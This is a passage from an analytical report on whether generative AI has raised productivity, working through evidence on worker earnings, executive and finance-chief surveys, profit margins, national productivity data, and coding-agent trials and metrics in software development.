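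The earnings result is consistent with the workers' reports being either accurate or somewhat exaggerated, because pay is a poor measure of what someone produces. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3 to 7 percent of a productivity gain reaches the worker as higher earnings, according to an interview with Humlum, *Generative AI is not replacing jobs or hurting wages at all*. At 7 percent, someone who became 2.8 percent more productive would earn about 0.2 percent more. Even a 20 percent productivity gain would raise earnings by only 1.4 percent, which is too small an increase for the study to rule out.

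The result for hours is more informative, because the study should have detected it if people had used the whole 2.8 percent to work shorter paid hours. They must have spent most of the saved time at work, or at least within their recorded hours, since the records may miss a salaried employee who finishes early. Some of it went to work that AI had created. TechRadar reports that chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4 percent of workers, including teachers who now check whether pupils used AI for their homework.

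The latest full version, from March 2026, still finds no effect on pay or hours, but it gives more detail on how jobs are changing. Employers have reorganised tasks around generating content, overseeing AI and fitting it into existing work. Humlum and Vestergaard also find that people who use chatbots have been moving into better-paid occupations where the tools are more useful, though too few have moved to raise average earnings.

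The records end in December 2024, so they don't cover any effect AI agents have had on pay and hours since. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours for individuals or for whole workplaces. But a workplace that produced more with the same staff at the same pay would look unchanged in these records.

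## Have companies outside software become more productive?

Companies outside software have become slightly more productive on average, though most have seen no gain from AI yet. Nine in ten executives surveyed by researchers and central banks late in 2025 said AI had made no difference to sales per employee at their firms. Profit margins at large American companies outside the technology giants have hardly moved in three years. But American finance chiefs' answers imply an average productivity gain of 0.6 percent in 2025, and economists who studied European firms estimate that adopting AI makes a company about 4 percent more productive.

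### What executives see in their own firms

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The American, British and German answers came from panels that central banks run to track the economy. The executives take part unpaid, and in America and Britain the organisers phone them first to confirm who they are. AI enthusiasts have no special reason to join, so the sample is probably less tilted towards them than McKinsey's.

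According to slides from the Bank of England, the survey asked executives how adopting AI had changed the quantity their firm sold per employee over the previous three years. Because the question was about quantity, a price rise shouldn't count as a gain. Eighty-nine percent reported no effect. The share was 91 percent in the United States and Germany, 89 percent in Britain and 79 percent in Australia. In an earlier version of the paper, from February, Yotzov and colleagues wrote only "over 80%", which is why people quote two different figures for the same survey.

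Executives chose among five answers, from a large fall to a large rise, with 5 percent separating small from large. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent, and calculated an average gain of 0.29 percent over three years, or about a tenth of a percent a year. If all of it came from the 11 percent of firms where executives noticed a change, those firms gained an average of about 2.6 percent. In Britain, the average was positive in every industry and highest in information and communications, which includes software companies, at 0.8 percent. Professional and scientific firms were next at 0.5 percent.

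Executives could easily miss a small productivity gain. Suppose 40 percent of a company's staff work in offices, and AI saves each of them 3 percent of the week, as it did in the Copilot trial. Even if the company turned every saved minute into extra sales, sales per employee would rise by only 1.2 percent, over three years in which its customers and competitors also changed. An executive who sees no gain in the accounts may reasonably answer that AI had no effect. If AI had raised productivity by half a percent at every firm that reported no effect, the true average gain would be about 0.7 percent, more than twice the published average.

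Yotzov and colleagues checked the American and British panels against other data. Over ten years, the executives' answers about sales and employment have tracked national figures, and their year-ahead forecasts have been accurate. This is good evidence that they know their own sales and headcount. It is less clear whether they can tell how much of those sales they owe to AI, because there is no record to check their answers against.

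Low use explains part of the result. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used some kind of AI, but that included robots and image-making tools, and only 41 percent used language models to generate text. Many firms had only just started using AI. In Britain, the share using it rose from 61 to 71 percent in less than a year, so some executives were judging a three-year period from only a few months of use. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. A US Census Bureau survey that Yotzov and colleagues cite found that only 18 percent of American businesses used AI in December 2025.

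The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, nearly five times as much as over the last three. Americans expect the most, at 2.3 percent, followed by the British at 1.9 percent and the Germans and Australians at 0.9 percent each. But 60 percent of executives expect no effect. The executives have a good record of forecasting sales and hiring a year ahead, which they have done many times, but the effect of AI over three years is much harder to forecast. Even if they are right, the gain would be less than half a percent a year.

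### Flat margins outside the technology giants

*AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as writing that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". His evidence comes from the accounts of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, excluding the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). Revenue per worker and profit margins (the share of revenue a company keeps as profit) have both been flat at the other 493. Fortune (2026) reported that between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, margins rose from about 15 to 25 percent at the seven and stayed around 10 percent at the rest.

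The contrast with the seven is weaker evidence than it seems. Several of them sell AI chips, computing power or software to the other companies, so their margins partly reflect sales of AI rather than gains from using it. The 493 also include some tech companies, such as the software makers Oracle and Adobe.

The flat profit margins of the 493 companies matter more, but they would reveal only a large gain in productivity. Suppose a company spends 20 percent of its revenue on wages and has a 10 percent margin. If labour productivity rose by 10 percent, wages for the same business would fall to 18.2 percent of revenue and the margin would rise to nearly 12 percent. Slok would see a rise of that size across 493 companies at once. A 1 percent productivity gain would lift the margin only to 10.2 percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Both figures assume that the company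 passed none of the saving on to customers or staff.

Revenue per worker has the same weakness, and it can change a lot for reasons other than AI. *Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?* (Duprey, 2026) cites Slok's figures showing that revenue per employee has dropped 14 percent since 2023 at companies in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American firms. AI is unlikely to have caused a drop that large, and the drop would hide a gain of 1 or 2 percent.

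An average can also hide gains at some companies when others lose. A retailer that uses AI to take customers from a rival raises its own revenue per worker and lowers the rival's, leaving the average unchanged. Similarly, a slump in one industry might cancel out a boom in another. Slok (2026) partly answers this objection in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, which examines the industries outside tech separately and finds margins "flat, cyclical or worse". Margins on consumer staples are stuck near 6 percent, and in health care they have halved since 2015. But health care's trouble began long before generative AI, and nobody knows how far its margins would have fallen without the technology.

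Slok's figures rule out a large gain that most companies have kept as profit. They are not enough to support his "zero," because a 1 percent gain would produce the same flat lines.

### Managers' optimism and their companies' results

Companies' statements to investors are also a poor guide to their productivity. Companies increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity on earnings calls with investors. Its effects are still unclear in national data, according to *AI and Productivity* (2026), a post by the St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks.

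Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, has examined with colleagues whether optimism about AI goes with better performance. They combined thousands of financial reports from American public companies with millions of employee reviews from the website Glassdoor, and with hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs over five years. Management's optimism had no measurable link to productivity, according to Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), an article by Ma. (The 90 percent in the headline comes from the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, so it is not a second confirmation.)

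The lack of a link between managers' optimism about AI and their companies' productivity is only weak evidence that the companies using AI most have gained nothing. If AI were raising productivity strongly wherever managers embraced it, companies with optimistic managers should have pulled ahead. But managers can praise AI to investors while few of their staff use it.

Ma and his colleagues found that companies whose employees felt better about AI were more productive. They also found that announcements of AI-related job cuts rose along with announcements of AI investment. Ma concludes that the layoffs make people fear for their jobs and turn them against the tools, which offsets the gains. That may be right, but cause and effect could also run the other way. A company in trouble tends to have low productivity, lay people off and collect bad reviews, whatever it does with AI. Share prices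 barely moved on average when companies announced AI layoffs, so they don't show which explanation is right. Investors seem to have expected neither a big saving nor a big loss.

### What finance chiefs credit to AI

A second survey, from the same winter, had more favourable results. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on responses from nearly 750 finance chiefs and other senior financial executives, most of them reached through a quarterly survey that Duke University runs with the Atlanta and Richmond Feds. The median company had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue.

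The researchers measured productivity in two ways. They asked finance chiefs how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, then subtracted the change in employees from the change in revenue. If AI raised revenue by 3 percent and staffing didn't change, the implied productivity gain is 3 percent, whatever the finance chief answered about output per worker.

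| Average effect of AI on labour productivity | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As finance chiefs report it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| As their revenue and staffing answers imply | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The 0.6 percent figure is the better test of Kutcher's claim, because a company's gain eventually has to appear in its sales or staffing. The figure stays the same when Baslandze and colleagues weight the sample to resemble the American economy.

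Most companies contributed nothing to that average, since the revenue and staffing answers for 2025 implied no gain for at least three-quarters of them. When asked directly, at least half of the finance chiefs still reported no rise in output per worker. The two surveys' results are therefore closer than their averages suggest, because both found gains at only a minority of companies. The surveys are not wholly independent, since Brent Meyer, an economist at the Atlanta Fed, co-wrote both papers.

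Outside software, the implied productivity gain for 2025 is about 0.8 percent in finance and roughly 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services such as retail and transport. If these executives are right, AI has made the average company outside software more productive, contrary to Kutcher's claim, but only by a few tenths of a percent.

Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't would be a bad way to test whether AI raises productivity, because better-run companies adopt it first. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms with higher productivity, more staff and higher pay were more likely to use AI. In a simple comparison, gains that came from good management before a firm adopted AI would look like effects of AI.

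Baslandze and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking only about changes that executives attribute to AI. If a well-run insurer's revenue grew 6 percent with the same staff, and its finance chief thinks it would have grown 5 percent without AI, only the remaining 1 percentage point counts, so the insurer's general success is excluded. On this measure, companies that had invested in AI gained 1.0 percentage points more in 2025 than companies in the same broad sector that had not.

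But the 5 percent is a guess, and the person guessing may have approved the spending on AI. Well-run companies may also be better at using AI, in which case a badly run one that bought the same tools would gain less than 1.0 point. And revenue rises when a company raises its prices, so some of the gain may not be extra output.

### The European estimate

The largest estimated gain comes from a study of more than 12,000 European firms by Aldasoro and co-authors at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender. They concluded that adopting AI raises labour productivity by 4 percent on average without reducing employment in the short run, according to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*. Medium and large firms gained most.

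To separate the effect of AI from that of good management, the researchers matched European firms to American ones similar in sector, size, investment intensity and other traits. They then used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI as a stand-in for the European firm's own exposure to it. The owner of a furniture factory in Lyon decides whether her firm buys AI, but she has no influence on how many American furniture makers buy it. So if European firms are more productive where their American counterparts use more AI, the skill of European managers can't be the reason.

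The calculation is easier to follow with invented numbers. Take two groups of European firms, one whose American counterparts use a lot of AI and one whose counterparts use little. Suppose 40 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second have adopted AI, and that revenue per employee is 0.8 percent higher in the first group. The two groups differ by 20 adopters per 100 firms, so if AI is the only reason for the difference in revenue, each adopter gained

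0.8% ÷ 0.20 = 4%

Economists call this an instrumental variable. The result depends on that "if" being true. American firms did not adopt AI at random. They may have adopted it soonest in kinds of business that were already growing faster on both sides of the Atlantic, for instance because more sales were moving online. The calculation would then attribute some of that growth to AI. Matching by sector and size reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

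The size of the gain also depends on the measure of productivity. Cebr (2026), a consultancy that drew on the study in a report for the bank HSBC, explains that the 4 percent refers to revenue per employee and comes mainly from capital deepening, which means that firms gave each worker more equipment and software. That raises output per hour, but the gain relative to everything a company pays for must be smaller, because the extra equipment and software cost money.

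In the American survey, capital deepening accounts for only about 15 percent of the gain, partly because American companies mostly rent AI by subscription, which accountants treat as a running cost rather than as capital. For most companies, that cost is small. Baslandze and colleagues put the median AI budget for 2026 at $35,000.

Even so, the 4 percent estimate is much higher than the gains European executives report. In Germany, 65 percent of the firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI. The average gain across all German firms was about a quarter of a percent, or around 0.4 percent per firm that used AI, which is a tenth of the estimate from company records. Some of the difference may come from firms that count as users but do little more than make pictures for their website, and some from gains that executives overlook. The rest may be growth in the American comparison that was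 wrongly attributed to AI. The 4 percent estimate is good evidence that the effect is positive, but weaker evidence of its size.

If the European productivity gain is real, it may not appear in profit margins, because part of it may have gone into pay. According to heise online's *Economically significant*, employees at firms that use AI earn more in some cases.

### National productivity

National figures add up the output and hours of all companies, so a widespread gain should eventually appear there. In the United States, output per hour in the business sector grew by 2.5 percent a year between early 2023 and mid-2026, up from 1.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2022, according to San Francisco Fed research covered in International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). Growth was faster during the technology boom between 1996 and 2004, at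 3.3 percent a year.

The size of the pickup depends on the years compared. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the slow growth of 2013 to 2019 as its baseline. Economists at the St. Louis Fed compared 2015 to 2019 with the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. They found that productivity grew a total of 1.89 percentage points more than it would have on the earlier trend, but stressed that the timing does not prove AI was the cause.

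| | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Pickup per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 1.3% (2013–2019) | 2.4% (since 2022) | 1.1 points |
| San Francisco Fed | 1.5% (2005–2022) | 2.5% (early 2023 to mid-2026) | 1.0 point |
| St. Louis Fed | 1.43% (2015–2019) | 2.16% (late 2022 to mid-2025) | 0.73 points |

AI was too rare at first to have caused much of this pickup. In February 2024, about halfway through the St. Louis Fed's period, 5 percent of American businesses used AI, according to a study of Census Bureau data that Yotzov and colleagues cite. Those businesses employed about 9 percent of workers. For AI alone to have added 0.73 points a year to national growth, they would have had to become about 8 percent more productive every year. Some workers elsewhere were using chatbots without their employer's knowledge, which would lower that number, but probably not close to the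 gains that trials find for a whole job.

Other causes explain a good part of the pickup. The San Francisco Fed attributes 1.3 points of the 2.5 percent to higher investment and to companies using their equipment and staff more intensively. Those factors contributed nearly twice as much as before, so they account for roughly 0.6 points of the one-point pickup and leave about 0.4 for everything else, including AI. Some of the investment went into building data centres for AI, which is different from becoming more productive by using them. Ma's article also mentions remote work and downsizing in industries such as technology as possible causes.

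National productivity can rise even when no company has become more productive. Suppose an economy has two companies that each pay for 100 hours of work. One produces $50 of output an hour and the other $100, so the average is $75. If 10 hours of work move from the first company to the second, the average rises to $77.50, a gain of 3.3 percent, though each company still produces the same amount per hour.

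Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, and judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far. They think the pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that were at work before generative AI spread, though they expect AI to have large and lasting effects in time. Axios's Courtenay Brown similarly reported on October 28, 2026, that AI was not yet clearly showing up in the national numbers, according to her colleague Peck.

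Productivity has grown much faster in the information sector, which includes software publishers, than in the economy as a whole, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). Part of the national pickup in productivity growth may therefore come from software, the industry Kutcher set aside.

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the study of customer-support agents, is more hopeful. In the McKinsey podcast interview *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, he says he sees early signs of AI's returns in the national statistics. He argues that companies first have to change their processes and retrain people, which takes effort but doesn't raise output right away, and that gains accelerate once this work is done. A slow start followed by a pickup would fit his argument, but higher investment and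 remote work could also have produced the pickup, and he gives no figure in the interview for how much of it is due to AI.

Brynjolfsson's view of the present is close to Kutcher's. He says the change is visible at particular companies but "not widespread across the economy yet".

### No gain, a small gain or an unmeasured one?

The two surveys of executives give very different estimates of how much AI adds to national growth. The American executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues put the gain at less than 0.1 percent a year, while the finance chiefs' answers imply 0.6 percent for 2025. Both are consistent with the San Francisco Fed's national data, which leave 0.4 percentage points a year unexplained, with a wide margin of error. Both survey estimates are above zero, as is the estimate from European company records, so if Kutcher meant that companies outside software have gained nothing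 at all, he was probably wrong.

Some of the gain may be real but not yet measurable. Finance chiefs reported a gain of 1.8 percent for 2025 when asked directly, three times what their revenue and staffing answers implied. Baslandze and colleagues suspect a delay, because better service or faster decisions can take a while to bring in money. They note that in each sector, the gain reported for 2025 is about the same as the one implied for 2026, which would make sense if better work in one year raised revenue in the next. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same people, so they may just reflect the same optimism. It is also easier to believe that AI has made staff more productive than to identify the revenue it brought in.

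The best reading of "yet to be seen" is that AI has produced a small gain, concentrated in a minority of companies, which most executives cannot distinguish from everything else that affects their sales. At a company with 1,000 employees, a gain of 0.6 percent equals the work of six people. Its chief executive could miss that in an ordinary year and honestly tell a central bank that AI had made no difference.

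## Is software development really the exception?

Software developers have probably gained more from AI than most office workers, and some software teams now deliver far more than before. There is much less evidence that their companies have gained. In a McKinsey survey from May 2026, a quarter of senior product and engineering leaders reported very large gains in a good share of their teams, but 30 percent said team productivity had fallen. Kutcher's exception seems to hold for only a minority of software organisations.

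### Do developers work faster?

Early trials of AI coding assistants found clear gains. Developers who used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, were 55.8 percent more productive at writing a simple web server, according to the literature review in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, those with an assistant completed 26 percent more tasks. Less experienced developers gained the most, as less experienced workers did in customer support.

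Then METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial and got the opposite result. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read and help improve) chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. They split large projects into tasks of an hour or two, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Every developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill could not distort the comparison.

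Tasks took developers 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, according to a later post by METR (2026). Yet the developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, Dubach (2026) notes on his blog. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and the developer would think it had taken about 50.

The result applies to 16 people who knew their projects well and used the tools of early 2025. That August, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 percent less. The margins of error are wide, from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the original developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones, so either group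 may have gained nothing.

METR doesn't trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

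Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but 2 with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial will show no gain from AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, suggests that this kind of bias matters. It estimates a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

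METR therefore thinks the new estimates are probably too low. But the speedup on the missing tasks may overstate AI's value, since a developer without AI might never have done a 20-hour job.

The largest recent study of coding agents is Microsoft's *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). In early 2026 the company gave its engineers wider access to two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which edit files and run commands on a developer's behalf. The study counted merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that have passed review and been added to the main code. It was not a randomised trial, so it used the records of engineers who never tried either agent to estimate how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged anyway.

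The adopters merged 24 percent more than that, with a margin of error from 14.5 to 33.7 percent. The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a drop small enough to be chance. Microsoft's engineers had already been using other versions of Copilot for years, so the agents' effect is in addition to any gains from those.

Engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who did may have been about to get busier anyway. Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested for this by analyzing the data as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. They found no gain after that date, which suggests that the adopters were not already pulling ahead. This doesn't rule out a project that kept many of them unusually busy from January. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI, and they found that this tool raised output about twice as much as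 Claude Code did.

Engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used a coding agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50 percent more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. These figures are a less reliable measure of the agents' effect, because engineers probably use agents most when they have the most coding to do.

### Why developers' own estimates are unreliable

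Developers' estimates of their own gains vary widely. The median respondent in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers said AI had tripled their speed, according to Bozovic (2026), in *They felt 3x faster with AI. The clock said 19% longer*. When METR (2026) asked about the value of their work instead, respondents said AI had made it 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026.

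The answers about speed and value can both be honest. A developer who works three times as fast may spend much of the time saved on things that weren't worth doing before, such as a nicer layout for an internal report. But METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in its 2025 trial had misjudged their speed. A first look at what some respondents had made public also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

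The illusion may come partly from how the work feels. Waiting for an AI model is less tiring than writing code, and a screen that fills with code in seconds looks like progress. Developers more easily forget the time they later spend reading and fixing that code.

Agents' logs don't solve the problem. In another exercise, METR (2026) had an AI model read transcripts of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same tasks. The estimates probably overstate the savings, because the transcripts leave out everything people did without AI. People also tend to work on things they know well, so they would have needed less time than an average engineer.

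Other surveys suggest smaller gains. Developers told DX, a company that measures engineering work, that AI coding tools saved them 3.9 hours a week on average, or about a tenth of a 40-hour week. In McKinsey's May 2026 survey, which Relyea, Lunawat and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the copilot*, describe, about 80 percent of software engineers reported an average productivity gain of around 3 percent. The top 20 percent averaged 55 percent. The mean across all engineers is then

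(0.8 × 3%) + (0.2 × 55%) ≈ 13%

Most of these engineers reported gains no larger than the 3 percent that office workers got from Copilot in their email. The high average comes from a fifth of the 198 engineers.

Developers' estimates of the time AI saves them can also fall while the tools improve. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68 to 26 percent in a year. The actual savings are unlikely to have fallen that much, since the tools got better. Developers have probably become more realistic, or have used AI for so long that they no longer remember how long things took without it.

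Most of this evidence fits a productivity gain of 10% to 25% for developers who use agents regularly. That is well above the average gain for office workers, but well below what many developers believe they gain.

### Do software teams deliver more?

A software team's output is the working software it delivers to users. Developers can finish more pull requests without increasing that output if the changes wait for review, fail tests or break something after release.

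Google's research group DORA runs a yearly survey on how well teams deliver software. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. DORA measures throughput, meaning the speed and efficiency of delivery, and instability, which reflects the quality and reliability of releases (TechTarget, *Google DORA*). Teams that used more AI had lower throughput in 2024 but higher throughput in 2025, when AI use was still associated with more instability (DORA, 2025).

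The change supports Kutcher's exception, since it suggests that teams had learned to turn faster coding into faster delivery. But the survey relies on what people say about their own teams, and teams that deliver quickly may be more willing to adopt AI. By then, according to RedMonk (2025), 90 percent of DORA's respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day.

Records from developers' tools are less encouraging. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that developers who used AI heavily completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more pull requests, but their organisations' delivery figures stayed flat. The average pull request was also 154 percent larger, and reviews took 91 percent longer. Faros AI sells software that tracks engineering work, so it benefits when managers distrust their existing figures. Still, its findings fit what consultants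 now hear from clients. "The bottleneck has moved from writing code to trusting it," Purna Doddapaneni, a partner at the consultancy Bain, told Evans (2026) in *Devs are coding faster. Coding reviews are eating the gains*.

Senior engineers and executives reached the same conclusion at a retreat in Switzerland in June 2026. According to Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), participants in many of the retreat's 40 sessions said agents produce code far faster than any team can come to trust it.

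The evidence on defects is less clear. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about DORA's 2026 report on the return on AI, says that incidents per pull request rose by 242 percent and monthly incidents by nearly 60 percent. If both figures were based on the same teams' totals, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but Microsoft and Faros AI recorded increases. The figures may come from different samples, or from averages that give small teams as much weight as large ones.

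The same post gives a smaller figure from DORA's own model, in which the share of changes that cause a failure rises from 5 to 6 percent. Suppose a team that used to release 100 changes a month now releases 124, matching the 24 percent increase found at Microsoft.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes released per month | 100 | 124 |
| Share that fail | 5% | 6% |
| Failed changes | 5.0 | 7.4 |
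| Successful changes | 95.0 | 116.6 |

Failures rise by about half, but the team also delivers nearly 22 more successful changes. Using AI leaves the team worse off only if each extra failure outweighs about nine successful changes. That could easily happen in a bank's payment system, but not in a staff lunch menu.

Automated checks are failing more often too. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that build success rates have fallen to 70.8 percent, a five-year low. A build turns code into a program that can run, and teams usually test the program at the same time. Some of the failures may be harmless, because an AI agent can see a build fail and fix the problem without taking up anyone's time. But O'Reilly also says that less of the code now reaches the version customers use, and harmless failures wouldn't easily explain that.

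### McKinsey's 25 percent

McKinsey's own figures make it hard to call software development a clear exception. Only about 25 percent of companies that use AI tools in software engineering have significantly improved their pace or output, according to a McKinsey session led by Michael Chui and Roger Roberts, "The technology shifts every business leader should be watching". Neely (2026), a consultant who summarized the session in *The 25 percent problem (McKinsey)*, adds that McKinsey blames the way companies are run more than the technology.

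The figure may come from the May 2026 survey, in which Relyea and colleagues found the same percentage. They surveyed 173 people at director level or above, in industries from finance to health care, and counted an organisation as having "meaningful" acceleration if more than a quarter of its teams had at least doubled their productivity.

That threshold is strange because a company can miss it despite gaining more than one that meets it. A company with 100 equal teams meets it if 26 of them double their output and the other 74 don't improve, which makes the company 26 percent more productive overall. If all 100 teams become 50 percent more productive, the company falls short, although its gain is about twice as large. So some of the other 75 percent of leaders may have seen large gains in their organisations.

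The 30 percent who reported a fall in team productivity are harder to reconcile with Kutcher's claim. They are about 52 of the 173 leaders, compared with about 43 who reported meaningful acceleration. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it is odd to single out software development as the one field where AI has paid off if declines there are about as common as very large gains. In July, a McKinsey newsletter (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that named software developers as the main example of workers who get faster without producing measurable gains for their companies.

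These leaders were judging teams, and a team can produce more while its company gets less for its money. Most businesses are overrunning their AI budgets as software teams rely more on automated coding, according to McKinsey research covered in Gross's (2026) *Enterprises keep betting on coding agents despite lackluster results*. Relyea and colleagues put the average cost of a software engineer worldwide at about $85,000 a year. If AI makes that engineer 13 percent more productive, the average gain in their survey, the extra output is worth about $11,000. A company that spends more than this on AI for each engineer gets less output per dollar than before.

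Most developers probably cost less than that, but companies pay for agents by use, so the heaviest users can be very expensive. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a Fortune report that the top user at Meta averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost $1.4 million at the list price of $5 per million tokens.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Company-level gains should be easiest to find at AI companies, since they have the newest models and employ many of the people who know how to use them. Two leading AI companies have reported very different results.

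Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Yet Google DeepMind reported the same month that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

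The two reports don't contradict each other, because Anthropic measured how much code was written and DeepMind measured the result the code was meant to produce. An engineer can improve a program by replacing 500 tangled lines with 50 clear ones, and an AI model can write 500 lines where 50 would do.

Even if all the new code is sound, its value doesn't grow in proportion to its length. Engineers write only what matters most when code takes a lot of work, but as it gets easier to produce, they also write experiments, extra tests and tools that one person will use once. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day, each worth $10 to the company. With AI the engineer contributes 4,500 lines, but the extra 4,400 are worth only 20 cents each. The engineer contributes 45 times as much code, but the value of the day's work rises only from $1,000 to $1,880.

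Pull request counts have a similar weakness, since a developer can split one change into three. Researchers have tried many alternatives without settling on any. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures in studies of coding assistants and productivity, though a typical study uses only five. They conclude that assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence is too fragmented for a simple, general answer.

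The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker measure of productivity. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. If explaining and checking a change takes an engineer as long as writing it would have, AI can write all the code without saving any time.

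Anthropic's revenue, which is closer to a measure of company output, rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Unless its staff also grew 14-fold, revenue per employee rose. But Anthropic sells AI, so much of the growth may reflect demand for its models and the computing power it rents to run them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Nobody outside the company can tell how much less it would have earned if its engineers had written the code themselves.

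Both companies also have reasons to present their figures in a certain light. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI speed up the development of its successors, and a 45-fold increase in code will please investors who believe in that plan. DeepMind had less to gain from reporting no speed-up, which makes its October report more persuasive. But its index isn't a pure measure of productivity either. If each advance is harder to make than the last, researchers may be getting more done even though the rate of progress is steady.

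DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since been more optimistic. In an interview published on November 29, he described AI's help in building better AI as a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed within weeks, or AI may help DeepMind release models more often without making each one much better than the trend would predict. He gave no measurement, so the October report is still the better evidence.

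Ordinary software companies have reported nothing as dramatic. British information and communications firms credited AI with a small gain of 0.8 percent, though their executives answered before the agents of 2026 were available.

### Why software might still be different

Software has an advantage over most other kinds of office work because a computer can check much of it. Developers write automated tests, small programs that run the software and compare what it does with what it should do. An agent can make a change, run the tests, read the error messages and try again many times before a person looks at the result. Nobody can test a marketing plan or a legal opinion this way, so someone has to read each draft.

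The work is also in a form that an agent can use. The code, its history and the instructions for running it are all on a computer, and teams commonly divide projects into tickets, which are short written descriptions of single tasks. A sales manager's job, by contrast, is spread across phone calls, lunches and unwritten knowledge shared by everyone in the office.

The tests and tickets let agents work for long stretches on their own. One senior engineer at Microsoft told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that a coding task often needed five to ten rounds of clarification, each taking the agent 10 to 15 minutes. That might add up to two hours, but the engineer spent most of that time in meetings or reviewing other people's work. Relyea and colleagues say some organisations now have agents write code overnight.

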